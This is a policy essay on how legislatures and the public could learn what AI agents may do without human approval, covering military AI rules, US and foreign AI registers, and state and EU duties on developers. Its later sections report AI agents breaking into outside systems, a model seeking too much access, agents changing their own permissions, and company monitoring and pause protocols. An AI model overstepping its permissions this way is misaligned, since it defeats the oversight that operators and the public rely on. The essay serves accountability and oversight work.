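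Even the full annex may be of limited use to the people who read it. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said he could not fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or outside experts. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope, and the public did not learn of the program for more than two years.

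Legislators would have trouble judging an AI agent's permissions if the rules barred technical staff from seeing them. For example, a limit of 20 disconnected servers an hour could be cautious or reckless depending on the network, and few legislators could tell which. At least one or two staff members with both security clearance and technical training should therefore see whatever the legislators see.

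Under the rules for covert action, the president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally informs the intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may inform only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. A finding can authorize a program that runs for years, so it is sometimes a standing permission. Deeks's proposed law for high-risk AI would copy this arrangement but would need to avoid the problem Rockefeller faced.

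Closed committees have real power. They can call officials back, and Congress can limit spending through its own classified annexes to the laws that fund intelligence agencies. But members cannot easily explain to voters why they cut a program or warn them about one they failed to stop, while the executive can point out that Congress knew about it.

### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on military and intelligence AI. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for how they use it. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days.

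Both deadlines fell on September 3, but the department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. The 2024 law gave it 30 days to tell the defense committees about a change to the directive, so if it has made a change without publishing it, the committees should know more than the public does.

Before the deadline, two former officials commented on the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, thought updating the directive made sense and might make it easier for the public to understand, but noted that the update's substance was unknown. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wanted Congress to write the new rules into law once they appeared. Horowitz doubted that everyone in the administration would feel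 bound by rules Congress set, a problem that also applies to reporting duties.

The annex may be harder for Congress to obtain than the directive. The memorandum names no congressional recipient for it, and the duty to report changes to Directive 3000.09 would not apply to an annex that, for example, let intelligence agencies' AI agents choose whom to monitor. If the annex delegated presidential authority over military cyber operations, the 2020 act's 15-day notice requirement would apply. Otherwise members may have to ask for the annex, as they did with NSPM-13, but they at least know that the White House ordered one.

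The memorandum contains a good model for notification. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report every exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and they may not leave this to a subordinate. The administration evidently considers a written notice, with a deadline and a responsible official, practical for national security agencies. Sending a copy to a cleared committee would add little work, although the White House might object on constitutional grounds.

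An international understanding on human control is even harder to examine. In November 2026, Voice of America reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks included that agreement. Taken literally, it might rule out weapons that current US policy allows. Legislators cannot tell whether Trump promised to change that policy or only described what the Pentagon believes it already does. They also have no text to check either country's conduct against.

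### What the next defense act could add

The two chambers have proposed different rules in their bills for fiscal year 2027. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets and let people supervise and stop them. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also encourages the department to use autonomous weapons widely.

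Target records would be valuable to Congress because they show what a weapon did under its permission. But requiring that these records be kept does not give legislators the right to read them. The committee also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Of the House proposals, Representative Carson's amendment on public summaries would help voters most. Representative Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, submitted a more limited change to the annual weapons report. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Omar, 2026) would add an assessment of how the department reviews and uses autonomous weapons in a way that ensures human command responsibility. The report would then cover use as well as approval. But an assessment can consist of general assurances, and Congress would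 learn more from a list of the commanders who may activate each weapon and the limits on their orders. Omar's office also listed a second amendment, which would clarify that human oversight applies to finding and tracking targets as well as attacking them.

A Republican colleague's proposal came closer to describing a permission. Barrett (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, sought reports on waivers that would state the "parameters and safeguards" for the weapon and the mission in which the department expected to use it. The current waiver notice requires neither. A submitted amendment may not get a vote, and either proposal would take effect only if the final act included it.

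The most detailed proposal is a separate Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (Schiff, 2026). It would require a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks involving AI weapons. Each weapon would have limits on its actions, targets, area and time, and could not widen them without explicit human authorization. A material change to its algorithm or set of targets would require a new review. The named commander would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. In a large operation, that officer might be far from the person who switched the weapon on, so a register would need to name both.

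The bill also takes the opposite approach from nuclear predelegation. Eisenhower's generals could use their authority if they lost contact with Washington, but under the HALO Act, an unmanned weapon that lost contact could attack only targets a person had already selected. This would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but an enemy could make the weapon much less useful by jamming its signal.

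Much of Senator Adam Schiff's bill would produce information that a legislature needs. It would require designers to let cleared Defense Department staff audit the technology, and MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* notes that it would protect employees who report misuse. Such employees could alert Congress to an undisclosed permission. But the bill, which Schiff introduced in June, did not get through committee, and the Senate's defense bill mainly follows a different proposal, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

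Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that in July the Senate got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed to begin debate on its version of the defense bill. Committee staff then negotiated a compromise with the House. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that people familiar with the talks expected the final package within days. The HALO Act, like the defense bill, will expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed it.

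Under the new Democratic majorities, Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and Adam Smith the House committee. Smith has promised to hear more public testimony from senior defense officials and restore the investigations subcommittee. Neither plan depends on the bill, and a hearing would be the quickest way to ask about the first annual report, the overdue directive and the classified annex.

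### Germany's approval in advance

Germany gives its parliament much more control over military operations abroad. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government normally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house, before it sends soldiers on an armed mission. Its request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, planned duration and expected cost, as well as the maximum number of soldiers and the force's capabilities. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later.

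The act makes exceptions where a full vote would take too long or the mission is minor. In an emergency, the government may act before asking for consent, but it must end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. For a small deployment, the government informs the members, and their consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5% of them ask for a full vote within seven days. A legislature could use the same method for less serious AI permissions, so that members could object to any of them without having to vote on them all.

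A German request includes the limits of a particular operation, which the American weapons reports omit. But the government could ask to send 500 soldiers with armed drones without stating whether a drone may choose its own targets. And because the act is about deploying soldiers, it is less clear how it would apply to an agent that attacked foreign computers from a server in Germany.

The Bundestag seldom refuses a mission, because a German government normally has a majority there. But the government still has to write down the limits and defend them in public before the mission begins. If the act also required the government to list the actions that machines may take without a human decision, members would vote on those permissions along with the number of soldiers.

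## Publishing the permissions of civilian agencies

Most US civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, but its form has no question about what a system may do without a person's approval. British and Dutch records at least cover human involvement. An Australian rule that takes effect on December 10, 2026 goes further by separating decisions software makes alone from those it only helps to make.

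### Who reports to the US inventory

The US inventory began with an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020. Congress then required it in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense act passed in December 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the details. Its main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and its list of questions is in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

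For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to report to OMB by December 22 and publish their lists by January 28, 2026. They had to include AI they were still developing or buying, pilots, systems in operation, and systems they had retired since the previous list.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. Other agencies leave out from theirs AI in national security systems and in most basic and applied research. M-25-21 also does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. Such a program could therefore cut off someone's benefits with no human decision and without appearing in the inventory.

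Agencies may withhold an entry from the public where the law allows it, but not to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. A register of AI agents' permissions could follow the same rules.

OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI in a much shorter form, unless the use is high-impact. The 20 include booking travel accommodation, managing social media posts, generating code and managing the security controls of computer systems, though most sound harmless, such as summarizing a long report. An agent could do any of the first four under a broad standing permission.

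The short form used in the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reveals little. The commission reports that it uses Microsoft's Copilot to prioritize and categorize incoming email, with between 1 and 100 users, but doesn't state whether Copilot may also delete or answer an email without asking.

### What agencies must state

On the full form, agencies give a system's name, purpose, expected benefits, stage of development, start date and supplier. They also describe its training data and state whether it uses personal information. The form has no field for what the system may do without human approval.

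A few fields come close to disclosing what an agent may do. Agencies must describe the system's outputs, so a careful official could write "issues refunds" instead of "recommends refunds", but the instructions do not require that distinction. A multiple-choice field covers the type of AI, but even if "agent" were one of the choices, readers would not learn what the agent may do. Agencies also state whether the system has an "Authorization to Operate", which is an official's acceptance of the security risks of running a computer system, not a standing permission for an agent to act.

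Agencies must answer nine more questions for high-impact systems in full operation. One is whether the system has a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. A "yes" could mean that a person approves every action, or only that someone can switch the system off after it has gone wrong.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* mentions a high-impact use at the Department of Veterans Affairs called "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". The name suggests the software may act on its own when it detects unusual network behavior. Patients might want to know whether it can disconnect a medical device, but the form does not require the department to say.

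M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but OMB recognizes in a footnote that a safety mechanism may have to act immediately, so requiring a person to approve its action would be impractical. The agency must still decide how to oversee the mechanism. An agency that lets such a mechanism act without approval has granted it a standing permission, but does not have to list that permission.

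### High-impact uses and waivers

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. The memo also lists purposes that count as high-impact unless the agency explains in writing why a particular use does not. These purposes include deciding on benefits, identifying criminal suspects and controlling the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure people.

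The "high-impact" label does not show whether a system acts alone. OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the label could apply both to a system that rejects claims itself and to one that only advises a clerk.

Agencies also apply the high-impact label differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares two parts of the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labeled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the only basis. Across the government, agencies exempted 110 uses that OMB lists as presumed high-impact.

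Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision at all (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It should also be much easier to determine whether a system may act without approval.

High-impact systems must meet minimum safeguards, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. An agent in a pilot could therefore act on real cases without the agency having to answer the nine extra questions.

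A chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. No one else can make this decision, and the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency tells OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. Since April 3, 2026, agencies have also had to publish a summary of each active waiver and the reasons for it. If a use is secret, the agency must still publish how many of its uses have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each.

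The Pentagon is exempt from the inventory, but it must also report waivers. The reporting requirement excludes AI in national security systems, so it would mostly cover administrative software.

A published waiver of human oversight would come close to disclosing a standing permission. But an agent that meets all the safeguards needs no waiver, however much authority it has. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) looked at four agencies' plans before the April deadline. Two agencies had not disclosed whether they had any waivers, and the other two did not expect to grant any.

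Langevin also found that M-25-21 dropped requirements to notify the public in plain language and to notify people whose rights a system affected. Someone who loses a benefit may therefore have to search an inventory to learn that AI was involved.

### What the 2025 figures show

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. It contains 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 are high-impact. GovExec reports that 56 agencies submitted information, while Brookings counts 41 agencies that listed individual uses. The other 15 probably reported only common commercial uses, as the International Trade Commission did, or no AI.

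Published figures for growth in AI uses differ because the 2024 inventory has two totals. OMB listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies in its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* on December 17, 2024, the day after submissions were due, and promised updates. The later total was 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. GovExec used the early total and reported growth of 105%. Brookings found 69%, which matches the later total and is fairer because the early count was incomplete.

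The counts of riskier uses have the same problem. CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) lists 227 uses that affected rights or safety, while Brookings gives 351 for the full year. The 445 high-impact uses in 2025 are therefore an increase of 96% over the first count or 27% over the second. Neither percentage is a reliable measure of growth, because the definition of these uses also changed between the two years.

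Even 69% probably overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use of AI had not changed much. The agency had begun to include research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51%.

Agencies had deployed or were piloting only about half of the listed systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the number as 1,818. Another 1,479 were not yet in use and agencies had retired 314, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's data.

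The count also doesn't show scale, because an entry might be one office's research tool or a system that handles millions of claims. Some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices. Not every agency gives its entries lasting identification numbers, so readers cannot always follow a system from one year to the next. The total would not change if an agency let 100 systems that used to draft decisions start making them.

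AI Analytics found that agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and gave no answer for 317. These figures make agencies look worse than they are, since agencies have to answer only for systems in full operation. Brookings found that more than 85% of those systems still lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have had little to report in January because the deadline for the safeguards was in April. Several added details around April, though some also removed the high-impact label from uses.

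If agencies leave required questions blank, they could do the same with a new question about permissions. OMB could prevent some of this by refusing incomplete entries, or by making agencies publish a reason for each blank.

### Britain, the Netherlands, the EU and Australia

Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for all central government departments in 2024, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments must explain how the tool fits into the decision and what people decide or review. A department that answers honestly would therefore disclose that a tool acts alone, but it need not state a spending limit or an end date for the tool's permissions.

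The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and includes algorithms that are not AI. Its standard has a field for human intervention, where an agency can explain how people check and correct the results. However, one study found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

The EU's AI Act requires a database of high-risk systems, but the public will not be able to see the entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. When Peljto and colleagues checked in February 2026, the database was not yet open to the public.

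Many agents with authority over money will never appear in the database. Nannini and colleagues explain that a customer-service agent that pays refunds is high-risk only if it is tied to decisions about credit or insurance. Otherwise, the AI Act mainly requires the agent's operator to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. The railroad's refund agent would probably not be listed.

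In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus package. They would postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. Providers would also no longer have to register a system in a high-risk field if they had judged that the system itself was not high-risk. Outsiders could then not see which providers had exempted themselves, whereas the US inventory at least marks its 110 exempted uses.

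A new Australian rule comes closest to requiring disclosure of standing permissions. From December 10, the Privacy Act requires government agencies and larger businesses to cover automated decisions in their privacy policies. The rule applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must separately list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds they contribute to. The rule applies to any computer program, whether or not it counts as AI.

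Australia's separate classification of government AI uses, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D*, has a single category for decisions that covers both AI that makes a decision and AI that substantially informs one. Its examples range from payment adjustments to recommendations for human decision-makers.

But the privacy rule only requires an agency to disclose the kinds of decisions involved. "Refunds for late trains" would be enough, without the permission's limit, who granted it or when it ends. Refusing a $35 refund might also be too minor to count as a significant effect.

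### A test of two German registers

Germany has no national register of government AI, so Peljto and colleagues tested two existing platforms against a detailed proposal for such a register. The proposal, written by A. Lorenz and published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in 2025, describes 30 fields and sets rules for checking, updating and explaining the entries. Peljto and colleagues turned it into checklists and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, not fulfilled or impossible to assess, using only what any visitor to the platforms could see.

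One platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, roughly "marketplace of AI opportunities"), covers AI in public administration. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, showcases 1,305 AI projects, mainly in research and industry.

Both platforms did fairly well on basic information. MaKI fulfilled 25 of 33 items and Plattform Lernende Systeme 23. They did worse on risk. Plattform Lernende Systeme published no risk or impact assessments. MaKI had fields for data protection assessments, but they were empty for every system in the study, with no explanation. Neither platform let visitors comment on individual entries.

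Outsiders could not check much of what would make the MaKI register trustworthy. Peljto and colleagues could not assess 12 of 17 items on traceability and reporting duties. For example, they could not tell whether anyone reviewed new entries or reminded agencies to update old ones.

MaKI's coverage was also incomplete. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 others that agencies were planning or shutting down. Participation is voluntary, and the study found no entries from the Federal Police or the Federal Criminal Police, despite credible reports of AI use in German law enforcement.

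The scores are only a rough guide, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. As with the US form, none of the checklist's 30 fields is specifically for what a system may do without approval, so a register could get a perfect score without disclosing any standing permissions.

### Whether public registers inform anyone

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands. In a 2024 study by E. Nieuwenhuizen, summarized by Peljto and colleagues, oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs said the information in Dutch registers was of limited use to them. Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

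Registers may also leave out the systems that matter most. C. Cath and F. Jansen found in 2022 that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial uses and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Someone could have read every entry and still have gotten the wrong impression of how those cities used algorithms.

But Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the entries made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Registering a permission could have a similar effect, because an official who must enter a daily limit has to find out whether there is one, even if the public never looks it up.

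It is unclear whether better entries would attract more readers, because the people in the Dutch study judged thin entries about algorithms, not precise statements of what an agent may do. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that registers meant to hold agencies to account should be written for intermediaries, such as watchdog groups. Passengers who are refused a refund would also need a way to find the right entry, preferably a link in the refusal letter.

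### A public entry for the refund agent

On the US form, the state-owned railroad might describe its refund agent's purpose as "process refund claims for late trains", whether the agent paid the refunds or only drafted them for a clerk.

The table shows that line rewritten as a disclosure of the standing permission, assuming that the railroad has given the agent its own login and built the daily cap into the payment system, and that only a person may refuse a claim.

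| Field | Public entry | On the 2025 US form? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and purpose | Refund agent; handles claims for late or canceled trains | Yes |
| May do without a person's approval | Pay refunds | No |
| Must leave to a person | Every refusal; some larger or unusual claims | No |
| Most it can pay | $25,000 a day for all copies together; the payment system blocks anything more | No |
| Approved by | Chief financial officer, under the railroad's refund rules | No |
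| Responsible official | Head of passenger claims, with contact details | An email address |
| In force | January 1 to June 30, 2027 | Start date only |
| How to challenge a decision | Write to the claims office, which must name the person who reviewed the claim | Only whether an appeal process exists, for high-impact systems in full operation |
| Last change | January 1, 2027: daily cap added | No |
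| Withheld | Limit per claim and fraud checks, to prevent false claims; next review in June 2027 | Whether the agency withholds the entry |

The line naming who approved the permission should also give the legal basis. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that a system authorized an agent, but not under what legal authority the agent acted or who is responsible for it.

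A passenger could use the entry to contest a refusal. Suppose someone files a claim at 2 a.m. and is refused 20 seconds later. According to the entry, a person must decide every refusal, but the speed suggests that nobody did. The passenger can quote the entry and ask who reviewed the claim.

A taxpayer could calculate the most the railroad has put at risk. The permission lasts 181 days, so the agent can pay out at most about $4.5 million. If the railroad's accounts later show $6 million in automatic refunds for the period, either the cap failed or the entry was wrong.

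Journalists could compare old and new versions of the entry. If the cap rose from $25,000 to $100,000, they would know whom to ask and could request the approval memorandum. They still could not judge whether the secret limit per claim was sensible.

Because OMB writes the reporting instructions, it could add most of these fields to the US inventory without a new law. To limit the work, it could start with one yes-or-no question: may the system take any action outside the agency's own drafts and analysis without a person approving it? Only agencies that answered "yes" would fill in the rest. The same question should go on the short form for common commercial uses, where a tool that suggests hotels now looks the same as one that books them.

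## What companies must disclose about their agents

California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose risks, safety policies and serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. None of the three requires a developer to list what its agents may do without asking for approval. In August 2026, members of Congress asked two companies for part of that information and received little of it.

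### Why a private permission can concern the public

Companies routinely delegate authority without disclosing it. A firm does not publish which managers may sign a $50,000 contract, and legislators rarely ask. A private company's authority comes from its owners, so the legislature's duty to limit the executive's powers does not justify inspecting the company.

The better argument for disclosure is that agents can harm outsiders. An owner may choose to risk the company's own money, but the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's AI assistant had agreed to nothing. Companies usually have to pay for the harm they cause, which makes them more careful, but this works only if the victim can find out whose agent was responsible and the company has enough money to pay. Disclosure should therefore depend on whom an agent can affect, and a company should not have to disclose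 an agent that only reorders its own printer paper.

When a company sells an agent to customers, no single firm knows everything the agent is permitted to do. Nannini and colleagues explain that under EU law the provider of the model, the provider of the agent built on it and the organization using the agent can be three different entities with different duties. In the railroad example, the software vendor knows which tools the refund agent has, but only the railroad knows about the limit it set of $200 per claim. A vendor can disclose its default settings and the widest permission its product allows, and the customer has to disclose the rest.

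An agent that acts on other people's platforms, such as a shopping agent, may need authorization from both its user and the platform. A US court appears to be moving toward this rule in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, according to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They argue that agents should identify their purpose and who authorized them, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents, since many now block them in secret. Both disclosures should be required together, because a platform that learns whose agent it is dealing with could use the information to shut out a competitor.

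Developers also run agents inside their own research and infrastructure, and these are the agents that most need public attention. The same company builds the agent, grants the permission and keeps the logs, so there is no customer or platform to notice a problem. The agents may also help build the next model, and a mistake could then affect everyone who later uses that model. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

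### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on what an agent is authorized to do. A small company that let another firm's model switch parts of a power grid on and off would have no obligations under SB 53, because it had not trained a frontier model.

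California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

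A company could do all this without describing any of its agents' permissions. Suppose it lets its agents start training runs and edit the code that monitors other agents. It could promise regular reviews of risky internal uses in its framework, and conclude in its quarterly summary that the risk of catastrophe is low. Both statements might be true, and the state would still not know that the agents can edit the monitoring code.

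Developers must also publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. They do not have to publish it until they make the model available to others, so a developer could use a model internally for six months without reporting on it.

SB 53 could still make voluntary statements about permissions enforceable, because large developers have to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework stated that no agent may change its own permissions, the state could penalize the company for letting one do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The risk of a penalty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

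New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

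The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the RAISE amendment, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. The developer must also provide quarterly summaries unless a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees otherwise. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with their addresses, major owners and three contact people. New York will have people to contact about an agent but will not know what the agent is allowed to do. The office may be able to require that information without a new law, since the statement must include everything the office requires.

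In both states, developers must report critical safety incidents, but an agent that exceeded its permission would rarely cause one. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If an agent deleted a hospital's billing records, the developer normally wouldn't have to report it unless the damage was catastrophic.

### The EU's duties on developers

According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

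It is unsettled whether this duty covers agents that a developer uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model behind its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face was internal and never on the market. If the duty begins only when a company markets a model, the AI Office could learn of an accident involving a commercial shopping agent but not one involving an agent used only in the developer's laboratory.

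Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, and OpenAI has signed all of it. Signatories commit to a process for reporting serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report covers the model's expected uses, including developing other models, and comes closer to disclosing internal agents than anything in the state laws. But a company could report that a model "assists with training research" whether the model proposes experiments or launches them on its own.

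| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Permissions | Risks and policies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Not required | Public framework; confidential summaries of internal risks | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Not required | As in California, in more detail | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Not required | Documents for the AI Office on request | Without undue delay |
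| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Expected uses only | Reports to the AI Office | Deadlines vary by severity |

In both states, developers have only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. To use these powers well against a dangerous agent, it would need to know what the agent could do. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

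### What companies publish by choice

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, is the broadest survey of voluntary disclosure. They collected public information on 30 leading agents and wrote to the developers for more. They found no published results of the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index covers agents on the market, so it provides no evidence about agents that companies use only internally.

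Companies are probably more open about permissions than about safety tests, at least for products, because customers need to know what each approval setting does. OpenAI's study of Auto-review and Anthropic's account of auto mode disclosed much more than a manual would, and Anthropic's included a case of its own model seeking too much access. The disclosures are valuable, but the companies chose what to count and which incidents to report, and neither document lists the permissions agents currently have inside the company.

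Reports on internal risk help legislators see how worried a company is, but legislators cannot test the company's judgment without knowing what its models had permission to do. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, assessed the danger that its models, including those its own staff used, would act on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. The company judged the danger very low but not negligible.

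OpenAI has since disclosed one internal rule in more detail. When automated monitoring raises an alert, it pages researchers and security engineers. They pause the agents' activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The disclosure specifies the trigger, the time limit and who decides, as a good register entry should. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's goal is for software to shut down the most serious cases automatically. That would be a new standing permission, and a mistaken shutdown could stop legitimate work, so OpenAI should disclose the permission's limits too.

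### The AI AGENT Act's registry

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a federal registry for agents that act for consumers online. He released a draft of the bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Like other pending bills, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

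The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office, would let people authorize an agent to shop, post or manage their accounts on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It would require the authorization to be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable", which is a good short definition of a well-made standing permission.

It would work in four steps:

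1. The company offering the agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may let it vouch for its own compliance at first.
2. The FTC, or an independent certifier it recognizes, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The user authorizes the agent, and the platform can verify that the authorization is real.
4. The agent keeps real-time records of its actions, which the user may see on request. The user can revoke the authorization at any time.

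Under the draft's sub-delegation rule, an agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed. If the user agrees, the second agent has the same duties as the first. For example, a calendar agent could not give a traveler's credit card to another company's booking agent without the traveler's specific agreement.

The registry would list companies that offer agents, not the permissions that users give them. Leaving out those permissions is mostly right for consumers, because publishing that a particular person lets an agent spend $300 a week on groceries would invade that person's privacy and help thieves. But the FTC could ask each company for its agents' default permissions and the widest permissions a user can grant, and publish both. The draft allows the FTC to set the authorized scope of access for particular kinds of business, so this request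 would be consistent with it.

The draft would require platforms to file their security standards for agents and to report each time they refused an agent access under those standards. The FTC would publish both, after removing personal and business-sensitive information from the reports. This would answer part of Pattison and colleagues' complaint about secret blocking.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out two gaps in the bill. It does not cover an agent that controls the user's own browser and so looks to the platform like the user. It also does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by booking a much more expensive hotel than the user expected. The agent's records would help establish what happened, but the hotel, the user and the agent's provider could still disagree about who should pay.

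### What House Democrats asked Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. On August 10, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, and 22 of them also wrote to Anthropic. The lawmakers also wanted Congress to hold hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

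Most of the questions were about the break-ins, but some came close to asking for a list of permissions. In the letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the members asked whether the company also used the same models internally, and for what purposes. They asked which tools, credentials and network access the models had that a public model would not. They also asked how many times in the past year an internal agent had gone outside its authorized boundary, for example by obtaining credentials nobody had issued to it or by changing its own permissions, and which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of a future one. The office also published a letter to Anthropic with nearly identical questions on all these points.

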